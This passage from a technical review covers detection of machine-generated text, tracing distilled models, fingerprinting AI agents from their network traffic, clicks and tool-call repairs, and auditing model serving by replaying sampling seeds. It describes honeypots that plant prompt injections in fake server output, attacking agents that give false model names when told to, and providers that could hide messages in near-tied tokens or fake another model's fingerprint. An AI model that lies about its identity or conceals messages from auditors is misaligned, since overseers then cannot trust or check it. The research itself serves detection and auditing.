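| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 92 → 87 | 49.0 | 87 → 47 | 21.8 |
| Greedy | 1 → 1 | 82.7 | 7 → 3 | 90.2 |

The SmolLM2 results are good evidence for inheritance. The models went through the same number of rounds under every decoding rule, but perplexity rose by only about 1.4 points with pure sampling, compared with 6 to 10 points with truncation or a lower temperature. Among the rules that sample, lowering the temperature also reduced diversity the most in both models, as the compounding calculation predicts.

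For GPT-2, however, pure sampling led to the highest perplexity of any sampling rule. Its text became more varied than human writing and lost nearly all resemblance to it. GPT-2 is weaker than SmolLM2, so its tail of unlikely tokens probably contains more mistakes, and without truncation each new model learns them. Truncation keeps many of these mistakes out of the training data, but each new model then learns from text that lacks the tail.

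In another experiment, Drayson and colleagues mixed human text into every round. Without filtering, the output still became easier for a detector to recognise over the rounds, so training on machine text can add to the trace. They then prevented the decline by using the detector to favour human-looking texts when selecting the training data. With equal amounts of human and machine text, models trained on the filtered data did better than models trained on the human text alone.

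All these experiments used models with no more than 360 million parameters and short rounds of fine-tuning. Developers of large models also select and mix their data, so a commercial model is unlikely to collapse in this way. Training on machine text does not always make a model less useful, either. *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT generated text on downstream tasks* (Anand, 2023) found that a model trained on ChatGPT's news articles did about as well on three language tasks as one trained on human articles. However, a model could lose rare words without doing worse on such tasks.

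### Tracing a teacher from its student

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output. If the student inherits the teacher's patterns, its own output might reveal which model was the teacher. This matters to companies whose terms forbid customers from using a model's output to train a competing model.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on the output of five open models: two from the Llama 3 family, two from Mistral and one from Google's Gemma 2 family. The tasks were summarising, answering questions and following instructions. They then used a classifier to pick the teacher from the five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

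The most obvious method failed. It assumes that a teacher assigns especially high probability to its own student's text, but Gemma assigned much lower probability to its own student's summaries than to those by other students. Comparing the wording of students and teachers did no better than chance.

Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house collapsed" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns and trained a simple classifier on which of these appeared. It identified the teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. A classifier that used the words and phrases themselves was right 44% to 68% of the time.

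These accuracies are well above chance but too low to support an accusation, and the true teacher was always among the five candidates. The experiment shows that grammatical habits pass from teacher to student, but it varied the teacher and kept the decoding rule fixed, so it did not test whether the effects of decoder settings also pass on. A follow-up could train each student on text from the same teacher at a different value of p, then test whether a classifier can tell the students apart when they all use pure sampling.

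An examiner with access to the models' probabilities can try to trace individual sentences. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher and the original student give to each sentence the distilled model writes. If the teacher's is much higher, the method attributes the sentence to the teacher, though the original student might occasionally have written it too.

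A provider could also deliberately watermark its output so that students inherit a known signal it could look for. The watermark need not make the output less useful for training. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), students trained on a watermarked teacher's solutions to maths problems did as well on two maths tests as a student trained on unmarked solutions.

### Detectors and newer models

Detectors usually do very well on text from the models they were trained on. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) collected text from 21 models under four combinations of temperature and truncation, and their best detector labelled up to 99.6% of tokens correctly. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also found high accuracy when the training and test essays came from the same model.

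Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how the arrival of new models affects the detection of machine-generated text. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite each of 4,000 scientific abstracts from 2009 to 2018. Each model reduced the abstract to bullet points and then expanded these into a new abstract. The researchers trained RoBERTa detectors on text from different selections of models and set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts.

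A detector trained on the model it was judging caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors. They caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a model with downloadable weights that Meta released in August 2026.

Age alone doesn't explain these failures. A detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. But a detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward. Detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models also failed on GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites.

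Vocabulary predicted most of the pattern. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the word frequencies P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

This measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical vocabularies and 1 for vocabularies with no words in common. Across pairs, detection tended to fall as the divergence rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two models whose vocabulary had moved furthest from their nearest predecessor's. An institution could calculate the divergence from a sample of a new model's text before deciding whether to retrain its detector.

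Decoding is unlikely to explain the collapses, since every model ran at a temperature of 1. But Nakajima and Mizuno don't list top-k or top-p values, and different defaults could have contributed.

Keeping old detectors in service also adds false positives. When the researchers flagged an abstract if any of the 23 detectors did, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If each detector had wrongly flagged 1% independently of the others, the rate would have been about 21% (1 − 0.99²³). A single detector trained on text from all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

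Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use, showed the same trade-off. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, compared with the company's advertised miss rate of 0.34%. Its miss rate was not significantly related to the models' release dates. The company replaced the tested version at the end of September 2026.

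Other evidence suggests that text is not harder to detect just because it comes from a newer model. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on text from newer models, probably because its training data included few of the older ones.

### Which traces age

Unlike the detectors that collapsed, the earlier classifier trained on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, works almost as well on newer open models as on GPT2-XL itself. The results differ because the two kinds of detector measure different things. The GPT2-XL classifier used only predictability and repetition, which decoding rules affect in similar ways in any model. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors learned from the words themselves, and a company can change the words its model tends to use whenever it repeats post-training.

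Results from EvoBench, which *SPADE* describes as covering several versions of each model, show a similar contrast. *WaveDetect* reports that the AUROC of Binoculars changed by at most 0.08 across versions of any model, and that of Fast-DetectGPT by at most 0.11. By contrast, the AUROC of a RoBERTa classifier changed by up to 0.55 across versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The probability-based detectors are stable but not good. Their average AUROC on EvoBench was 0.74 to 0.84, and on Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts both missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites. Changed decoding settings are a bigger risk to these detectors than new releases are. For classifiers that learn vocabulary and style, a new generation of models is the greater risk, and fine-tuning on human text is a serious risk for commercial detectors.

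Inheriting a trace from a teacher model mainly affects attempts to infer the student model's decoding rule. An examiner who finds words missing from the student's text might conclude that the student's software truncates, when only the teacher's did. Inheritance would do less to help the student's text pass as human, because human writing would still contain the missing words.

### Whether people now write more like machines

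A detector can also become less accurate because human writing changes. Suppose an assistant uses a certain word in 20% of abstracts and people use it in 1%. An abstract by the assistant is then 20 times as likely to contain the word as one by a person. If people start using the word in 5% of abstracts, that ratio drops to 4.

Published text shows signs of such a change. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that language models had altered up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024 and had a part in at least 13.5% of that year's biomedical abstracts. But these figures measure how much text the models helped to write, so they don't show that people writing without help have adopted the models' style.

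Nakajima and Mizuno set their thresholds on abstracts from before 2019, so the 1% false-positive rate applies to how scientists wrote then. If unaided writing has since become more like the assistants' style, the same thresholds would wrongly flag more people. Testing this would require recent writing that is certain to be unaided, such as supervised exam essays, because published text can no longer be assumed to be.

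### Measuring the rate of decay

A repeated test could separate an ageing detector from a fading trace. For each new model v, researchers would generate text from the same prompts and measure the detection rate D at a 1% false-positive rate, using one detector retrained on v and another that they never update:

ageing(v) = D(retrained, v) − D(frozen, v)

If the retrained detector also began to fail, that would mean the new model's text contained less evidence. Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest that this hasn't happened in scientific abstracts, where retraining brought detection back to nearly 100%. The evidence has changed, and frozen detectors were trained on the old kind.

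Failures are better measured by the share of releases that defeat a detector trained on all the company's earlier models than by a yearly average, which would be misleading because the drops are sudden. Two of 20 releases (10%) defeated such a detector, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If the rate were 10% and failures were independent, a detector would have only a 35% chance of getting through ten releases without a collapse, even if it were retrained after each one.

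The test should also include a detector that uses only predictability and repetition, and generate text from the downloadable models under both pure sampling and one fixed, strict decoding rule. If decoding artifacts are independent of the model, that detector's results under the strict rule should stay steady from one release to the next, even when a new vocabulary causes the other detectors to fail. A new sample of supervised human writing each year would show whether the false-positive rate was also drifting.

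## Identifying AI agents from what they write and do

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software called a harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out each action the model requests, and returns the result so the model can choose its next action. A website owner can see a visiting agent's page requests, clicks and keystrokes, and someone defending a network can see an attacking agent's logins and commands. Neither sees the agent's instructions, its reasoning or the model's probabilities.

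Such an observer may want to know whether the visitor is an agent or a person, which model drives it, or who operates it. Each question requires different evidence. A site owner might recognise an agent by its browser without learning anything about the model. Thousands of unrelated people can run the same model in the same harness, so identifying both does not identify the operator.

### Why decoding artifacts are weak evidence here

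To click a button, a model might write `{"action": "click", "x": 412, "y": 318}`. The format determines the brackets, quotation marks and field names, and the button's position largely determines the numbers. Commands and code leave more choice, but syntax and existing file names still force much of their wording. Every decoding rule allows a token that the model considers almost certain, so a forced token doesn't reveal which rule was used.

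With the earlier exclusion rate of 4.7% at p = 0.95, each free token inside the nucleus adds a little evidence for a machine:

−ln(1 − 0.047) ≈ 0.048 nats

A nat is the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms, and evidence from independent tokens adds up. To favour a machine by 100 to 1, the observer needs

n = ln 100 / 0.048 ≈ 96 free tokens

An agent with five free tokens per action would supply that many tokens in about 20 actions. With one free token per action, it would need almost 100 actions.

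As with ordinary text, the observer would also need the model, the decoding rule and the full context, which for an agent includes every page or file it has read. A site owner usually doesn't have the tokens, because the harness has turned them into a click. Only someone who runs the model, such as its provider, could check the tokens directly.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* that a watermark in a model's text may disappear when a response becomes a tool call. Some researchers therefore watermark the agent's choice of actions, for instance by making it favour one of several tool sequences that do the same job.

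Ordinary text analysis also does badly on agents. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) tried to identify which of six models was running an agent when all six claimed to be GPT-4o. A classifier based on wording was right 30% of the time, and choosing the model that gave the output the lowest perplexity was right 53% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

### Telling an agent from a person

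Agents may be rare among the people they imitate, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose agents write 100 of the 100,000 messages that a service receives. A detector that catches 65% of agent messages at a 1% false-positive rate flags 65 agent messages and 999 human ones, so only about 6% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.065%.

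Website owners have a better chance of identifying AI agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that bots produce 30% to 50% of web traffic, although this includes search-engine crawlers and other simple programs.

Website owners also have better evidence than text. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to a test website 30 times each. Three were the open-source harnesses AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running GPT-5.4-mini. The others were the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Thirty people and three traditional crawlers also visited the site.

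The table shows how well a classifier identified the visitors from each kind of evidence. TLS is the protocol that sets up an encrypted connection, and HTTP headers are the details a browser sends with each request. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a visitor's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct.

| Evidence | Overall accuracy | F1, people | F1, Browser Use | F1, Gemini |
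|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| TLS settings | 77% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0 |
| HTTP headers | 82% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row leaves out the crawlers, which don't run the script that records behaviour. TLS and HTTP evidence could not identify Gemini at all because its connections were almost identical to those of Claude and ChatGPT, but mouse movements and keystrokes separated the three.

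These signals come mainly from the harness and the computer it runs on. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern used the same model but left different traces, such as Skyvern filling in forms without any keystrokes. One of the TLS signals, the order in which a browser lists its preferred ciphers, depends on whether the computer has hardware for a particular kind of encryption. Most of the network evidence should stay the same if only the model changes, but a new harness could replace it. Kang and colleagues didn't test later versions of the agents or agents that try to hide.

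The true false-positive rate could also be nearly 10%, even with perfect accuracy on 30 people. The participants all used a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so the high scores for people on TLS and HTTP evidence may partly reflect features of that one computer.

Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish six LLM-based agents from people and from one another using only the network, HTTP and browser data from a single request. They sent the agents to nine websites they had set up with different defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools, and some agents got past every defence. Their sample of legitimate visits came from their own machines, so it may not represent the variety of real users.

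They also found that stealth tools often made agents easier to detect. Browser Use may show why. It hides one of the usual signs of an automated browser, but Kang and colleagues found that 89% of its requests combined headers in ways that no real browser would.

An observer can also identify an agent by provoking a response. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in a fake server's command output. They assumed that a simple script couldn't answer a human-like question and that a person couldn't answer as quickly as a language model, so they treated a fast, sensible answer as a sign of an agent. This test relies on the model's tendency to follow instructions.

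Newer models often recognise such tricks. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted a request for the agent's identity in 30 simulated attacks by five models. The agents sent 27 replies. None contained the model's real name, though the replies would still reveal that a language model was attacking. All five models identified the request as a prompt injection, and some concluded that the server was a trap.

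### Naming the model from its clicks

Website owners who know that a visitor is an agent may be able to work out which model it runs on. They could then block that model or choose an attack that works on it. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models the same 1,050 research and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, and the researchers reduced each session to 41 measurements.

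The highlighted F1 score of 0.96 is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. Averaged over all 14 models, the score was 0.73 to 0.79 depending on the tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The average rose with session length, from 0.27 after ten recorded events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

Changing the harness removed the signal that identified the model. The researchers repeated the test on six models with two harnesses: Midscene.js, which gives the model only screenshots, and Browser Use, which also gives it the page's text. Each cell in the table shows the F1 score on Wikipedia, then on Amazon. Random guessing would score about 0.17.

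| Classifier trained on | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.10 / 0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10 / 0.21 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.74 |

An agent's fingerprint depends on the combination of its harness, which determines the available actions, and its model, which determines how the agent uses them. A site owner therefore needs examples of each model in each harness. The fingerprint also depends on the site. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia.

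Timing was the strongest clue, including how long a model paused before acting and how much the pauses varied. Some of the timing differences may come from the computers that run the model. For three downloadable models, the score was about 0.84 when training and test sessions used different serving programs, and 0.94 to 0.97 when training covered both programs. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't vary the hardware or its location, and none of their experiments isolates the effect of the decoding rule.

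An agent's operator can disrupt the classifier, but only temporarily. Random delays between actions sharply lowered its score, as did a prompt that told the agent exactly how to browse. In a test with four models, that prompt reduced the score from 0.92 to 0.44. After retraining on sessions with the new prompt, the classifier scored 0.96.

Models missing from the training data are harder to detect. For most models, the AUROC for telling an unknown model from known ones was above 0.60, which is far from reliable. Seed-2.0-Lite was easy to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, its AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the four task sets.

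### Failed tool calls and repairs

Zhao and colleagues get more information from each action by choosing tasks that tend to go wrong. They ask an agent to make a tool call containing an exact copy of an awkward string, such as an identifier with an invisible character in the middle. GPT-4o usually copied the identifier correctly, while the Llama 3 models often added a line break that made the call invalid. The harness then returned an error message, and the agent tried again.

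The first failure depends heavily on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because different tokenizers split the string in different places. The repairs depend on the model. Llama-3-8B often cut the string short and failed again, while the 70B version, which has the same tokenizer, more often corrected the formatting. If E is the outcome of the first attempt and rₜ is the repair at step t, the probability of the whole sequence under model M is

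P(E | M) · P(r₁ | E, M) · Πₜ≥₂ P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁, E, M)

The researchers estimated these probabilities from 50 test strings and used another 50 to identify the model. For each string, they divided the logarithm of this probability by the number of repairs so that long sequences wouldn't dominate. They then chose the model with the highest total.

With all 50 strings, this identified the right one of six models 96.0% of the time. Ten strings gave 92.8%, and one gave 65.2%. The first outcomes alone gave 66.8%, almost exactly what perfect knowledge of the tokenizer would allow. Two of the six models had a tokenizer of their own, and the other four formed two pairs that shared one. Someone who knew only the tokenizer would always be right about the first two and right half the time about the other four:

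(2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 6 ≈ 66.7%

The method's accuracy stayed above 94% with three different system prompts, the instructions an operator gives a model at the start. Zhao and colleagues also report that the method still worked at temperatures up to 0.8. This is good evidence that the signal doesn't depend on one decoding setting.

However, the harness stayed the same throughout. A harness that cleans up strings before passing them to a tool could erase the tokenizer's trace, and one that stops after the first error would hide the repairs. The tester must also be able to give the agent instructions, so the method suits a customer checking a service better than a website owner watching a visitor.

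Wang and colleagues designed a similar check for developers who want to know whether a provider is serving the model they pay for. They wrote three pairs of small coding tasks to see whether an agent tests its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a specification contradicts a test. Using separate reference data for each of three harnesses, they picked the correct model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases. When they added models without reference data, they got about 80% balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight.

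This signal comes from the model's decisions within a known harness. Wang and colleagues caution that a match doesn't prove two models have the same weights. They also cite work on how a provider could train a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint.

### Agents that attack networks

A network defender can control what an attacking agent finds, but can't give it test tasks. Pasquini and colleagues built fake services that offer something worth stealing, such as access keys for electrical substations. To open a session, the agent has to enter the name of its model in a field that looks like part of the protocol. To get the keys, it also has to write several short documents, including a log entry and a risk assessment.

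The researchers tested 15 models in several harnesses, with seven attack goals. The agents often gave false names. On one service, 13 of the 15 models gave their name at least once as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired model. Across the three services that asked for a name, the first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs. Taking the first valid name that wasn't on a list of common false names raised accuracy to 89%.

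If an agent gave no usable name, the researchers compared its writing with samples from each model. The table shows the accuracy on two of the services, where guessing would be right 7% of the time.

| Evidence | Tool server | Change-approval desk |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% |
| Writing | 45% | 54% |
| Writing, with a goal not seen in training | 36% | 54% |
| Writing, with a harness not seen in training | 41% | 51% |
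| Declared name, or writing if there is none | 91% | 92% |

Most of the overall accuracy therefore comes from agents giving their own names. An agent might get its name from training or from settings in its harness, and the experiment doesn't show which. The writing reflects the model, and it remained fairly recognizable when the harness changed.

An operator can easily tell an agent to lie about its name. When researchers instructed six models to give a false name, the models did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying models from their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. Both of these writing-based figures are higher than in the main experiment, but this test covered a single goal, so the small drop is more informative than the accuracy level.

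Shell commands may reveal more about an agent's underlying model than prose does. Pasquini and colleagues describe another method, Trace, which used the commands an agent ran to identify its model family correctly in 98% of sessions. The test included only seven candidate models, each from a different family, and a single attack scenario.

Researchers also identified the harness from signals unrelated to the model's word choice. Some harnesses hide part of a password or access token before passing it to the model. If the agent later tries to log in with the shortened version, the defender can tell which harness shortened it. The defender can also delay a response for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, or check whether it sends several requests at once or one by one.

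In 92% of runs, these tests correctly identified which of four harnesses was used. The model's behavior can still interfere with identification, for example when it makes one request at a time although the harness allows several. Claude Opus 5 was also the only model that ran in Claude Code, so the results for that harness can't fully separate its effects from the model's.

### Linking agents to an operator

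None of these methods identifies the person or organisation behind an agent. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish what carries out an attack from who is behind it. They cite a case where Unit 42, a Palo Alto Networks team that investigates cyberattacks, found that an attacker was running DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes Agent. The evidence came from logs and configuration files that the attacker had exposed by mistake. Even if investigators were certain of the model and the harness, both are publicly available, so other people could be using the same combination.

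The closest thing to evidence about operators comes from *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), in which one language model held ordinary conversations with agents built from six models and 40 system prompts. A simple classifier identified the right model 98% of the time from the wording and punctuation of a few replies.

This is far better than the 45% to 54% that Pasquini and colleagues got from attackers' writing. White and colleagues had fewer candidates, and their model had several replies of free prose from each conversation. Their training data also included the same prompts and topics as their test data.

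Another experiment tested whether two conversations could be identified as coming from the same agent, even if its system prompt wasn't in the training data. The AUROC was 0.77 for one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. The agents in each pair used the same model and could differ only in their prompts, so this signal must come from how the prompt changes the model's replies.

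Decoding settings again had little effect. In tests on one model, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 altered the AUROC by less than 0.03. Having another model paraphrase every reply lowered the AUROC by 0.10, but using ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94.

The researchers also tested the method on conversations with suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. After they removed repeated messages, the method identified whether two conversations were with the same account with an AUROC of 0.81. Nobody had confirmed that language models wrote the suspected scammers' messages, so some accounts may have belonged to people following a script.

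White and colleagues use a shared prompt as a proxy for a shared operator. This would mistake two criminals who buy the same ready-made prompt for one, and would count a criminal who uses several prompts more than once.

The base-rate problem also arises when investigators search for links among many accounts. With 50 conversations per agent, the study at one threshold identified 76% of true matches and wrongly matched 7.3% of unrelated pairs. Comparing 1,000 unrelated accounts with one another would involve 499,500 pairs and produce about 36,000 false matches at that threshold.

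## Checking a model's output by replaying its sampling

Someone who has a model, the exact prompt, the decoding settings and the sampling seed can check how a text was generated by repeating the sampling and seeing whether the same words come out. Providers can check their own servers this way, and customers can check whether a company is running the downloadable model it advertises.

Such checks could catch faults that users notice only as odd behaviour. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Nobody detected the bug for weeks, although it put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts.

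### How a seed fixes the token

A computer calculates its random numbers from a seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. Most current software for running language models, including the widely used vLLM, turns these numbers into tokens by Gumbel-max sampling. It adds random noise gᵢ to each token's score and picks the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T·gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

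Each uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and T is the temperature. Truncation sets the scores of excluded tokens to minus infinity, so the sampler never picks them.

Suppose nucleus sampling has left three words in the weather example, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50.

| Word | Score | Random number | Noise | Total at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 3.31 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 3.12 |
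| cold | 2.61 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 4.11 |
| wet | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 2.47 |

The software writes *cold*, and anyone who repeats the calculation with this seed also gets *cold*. Across many seeds, the three words still appear with their usual probabilities of 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses vLLM's equivalent version of the Gumbel method to explain why it picks each token i with probability pᵢ. vLLM draws a number qᵢ for each token from an exponential distribution and picks the token with the largest pᵢ/qᵢ. The inverse, qᵢ/pᵢ, behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ, and the chance that token i has the shortest wait is exactly pᵢ. Taking logarithms turns pᵢ/qᵢ into ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ, and −ln qᵢ is the Gumbel noise.

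### Why the texts may not match

An auditor who reruns a model to check a text may get a different text from the same prompt, even under greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 greedy runs of Qwen3-235B on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

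The cause is that computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. One user's scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines made the order independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for 1,000 short responses from 26 seconds to 42.

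Rounding changes the token only when two totals are almost equal. At a temperature of 0.42, the totals in the example would be 3.23 for *sunny* and 3.24 for *cold*, so a change of 0.01 in one score could reverse their order. The new word then changes the context for every later token.

### A score that allows for near-ties

Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, deals with both problems. The verifier doesn't generate a text of its own. It runs the prompt and the provider's whole output through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at each position after the words the provider actually served. One mismatch therefore can't derail the rest. The verifier then adds the seeded noise and measures how far the served token fell short of the winner:

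margin = total of the replayed winner − total of the served token

In the example, serving *cold* gives a margin of 0, and serving *sunny* gives 4.11 − 3.12 = 0.99. In the near-tie at a temperature of 0.42, serving *sunny* would give less than 0.01. A token that truncation should have excluded has an infinite margin, so the method caps large values. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is too far above that of trusted runs.

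Counting matches would discard much of this information. In the experiments, 76% to 85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed, because many tokens are nearly certain whatever the noise. Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% matched with the right seed, although the rates were only 97% and 95% for two honest set-ups of their largest model.

Tokens that weren't the model's first choice are a much better test of the seed. Liu and Han rebuilt the noise for texts from two small models and recovered at least 97% of these tokens with the right seed, compared with 4% with another seed. Each match therefore favours the right seed by about 24 to 1. If the matches were independent, five of them would favour it by about eight million to one. The absence of excluded words from a 100-token passage gave only 120 to 1. An examiner who had tried a million seeds would have to discount the result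 to account for the number tried.

A seed can also leave a trace that is visible without replay. If a program sends vLLM a batch of different prompts with one seed, every response gets the same noise at the same position, so sampling tends to pick the same words there. In five models, 6% to 9% of texts opened with the same three words as another text in the batch, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed. Liu and Han compare this to a watermark without a key, but it is a decoding artifact because it is unintended.

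### How many tokens the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three open models with deliberate faults. Two of the faults involved quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save money and slightly changes the scores. One reduced the model's weights to 4 bits, and the other reduced its cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens to 8 bits.

The table covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model, and uses honest runs on two kinds of chip as the baseline. It reports AUROC over only those thresholds where the check wrongly flags at most 1% of honest batches, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5.

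| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result, an AUROC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, uses the ordinary measure. On the two smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault, including the wrong temperature.

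The temperature error goes undetected on the largest model because it disturbs the replay less than a change of chip does. In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 widens *cold*'s lead over *sunny* from 0.99 to 1.15, so *cold* still wins. With the wrong temperature, only about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.21. When an honest provider used a different chip from the verifier, about one in 1,000 had a margin above 4.02. When both sides used the same chips and software, the temperature error could be detected, again with a few thousand tokens.

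The text's average surprise, which can be measured without the seed, also revealed the higher temperature. But a dishonest provider can manipulate that measure. When the researchers lowered a 4-bit model's temperature until its average surprise matched the original model's, that measure performed near chance, but Token-DiFR could still detect the 4-bit model.

The 1% false-positive rate depends on which runs count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, using Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM produced margins about as large as the 8-bit cache did. The main comparison excluded those runs, and including them made the 8-bit cache hard to detect. Even at 1%, a provider that checked one batch an hour would get a false alarm about every four days, so it would need to confirm each alarm on fresh output.

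### Recording enough for an exact match

Tolerating small differences also lets a dishonest provider hide messages in its choices between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows how to prevent this. Repeated runs on NVIDIA chips gave bit-identical results if the chip type, weights, software versions, division of the model among chips, and number of requests processed together all stayed the same. Only the number of requests changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one number per step. Some software for quantized models was an exception because it adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

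These records cover only the calculation of the scores, so a log also needs the seed and decoding settings. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs with a fixed sampling seed matched exactly on two machines with H100 chips. Scores from an older A100 chip differed by about 0.0000001.

An auditor can check a random sample. If a provider misreports a fraction f of its records, the chance that k checks find at least one false record is

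1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 0.1%, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance.

The provider can instead supply a cryptographic proof that it did the calculation correctly. This can let the auditor check the output without the weights, but the guarantee may be loose. At the default setting of *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies verifiable computation to randomly chosen requests. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it detected a substituted model in at least 42% of requests, but 8-bit quantization in as few as 1.3%. At a 1.3% detection rate, an auditor would need about 230 checks for a 95% chance of catching a provider that always used 8-bit quantization.

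### When the auditor can only send queries

Most customers can't get the seed. They can still estimate some decoding settings from repeated queries, as described earlier, or test whether the service behaves like a reference copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test. They send the same prompts to both and compare how similar the responses are within each set and between the two:

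distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Their similarity score counts the positions at which two responses have the same token or character. For one-word weather forecasts, the score is 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. If the reference uses pure sampling and the service uses a temperature of 0.5, the expected distance is 0.34 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.42, or about 0.07 when calculated from the unrounded values. To test whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the researchers draw both sets of responses from the reference many times and count how often the distance is at least as large.

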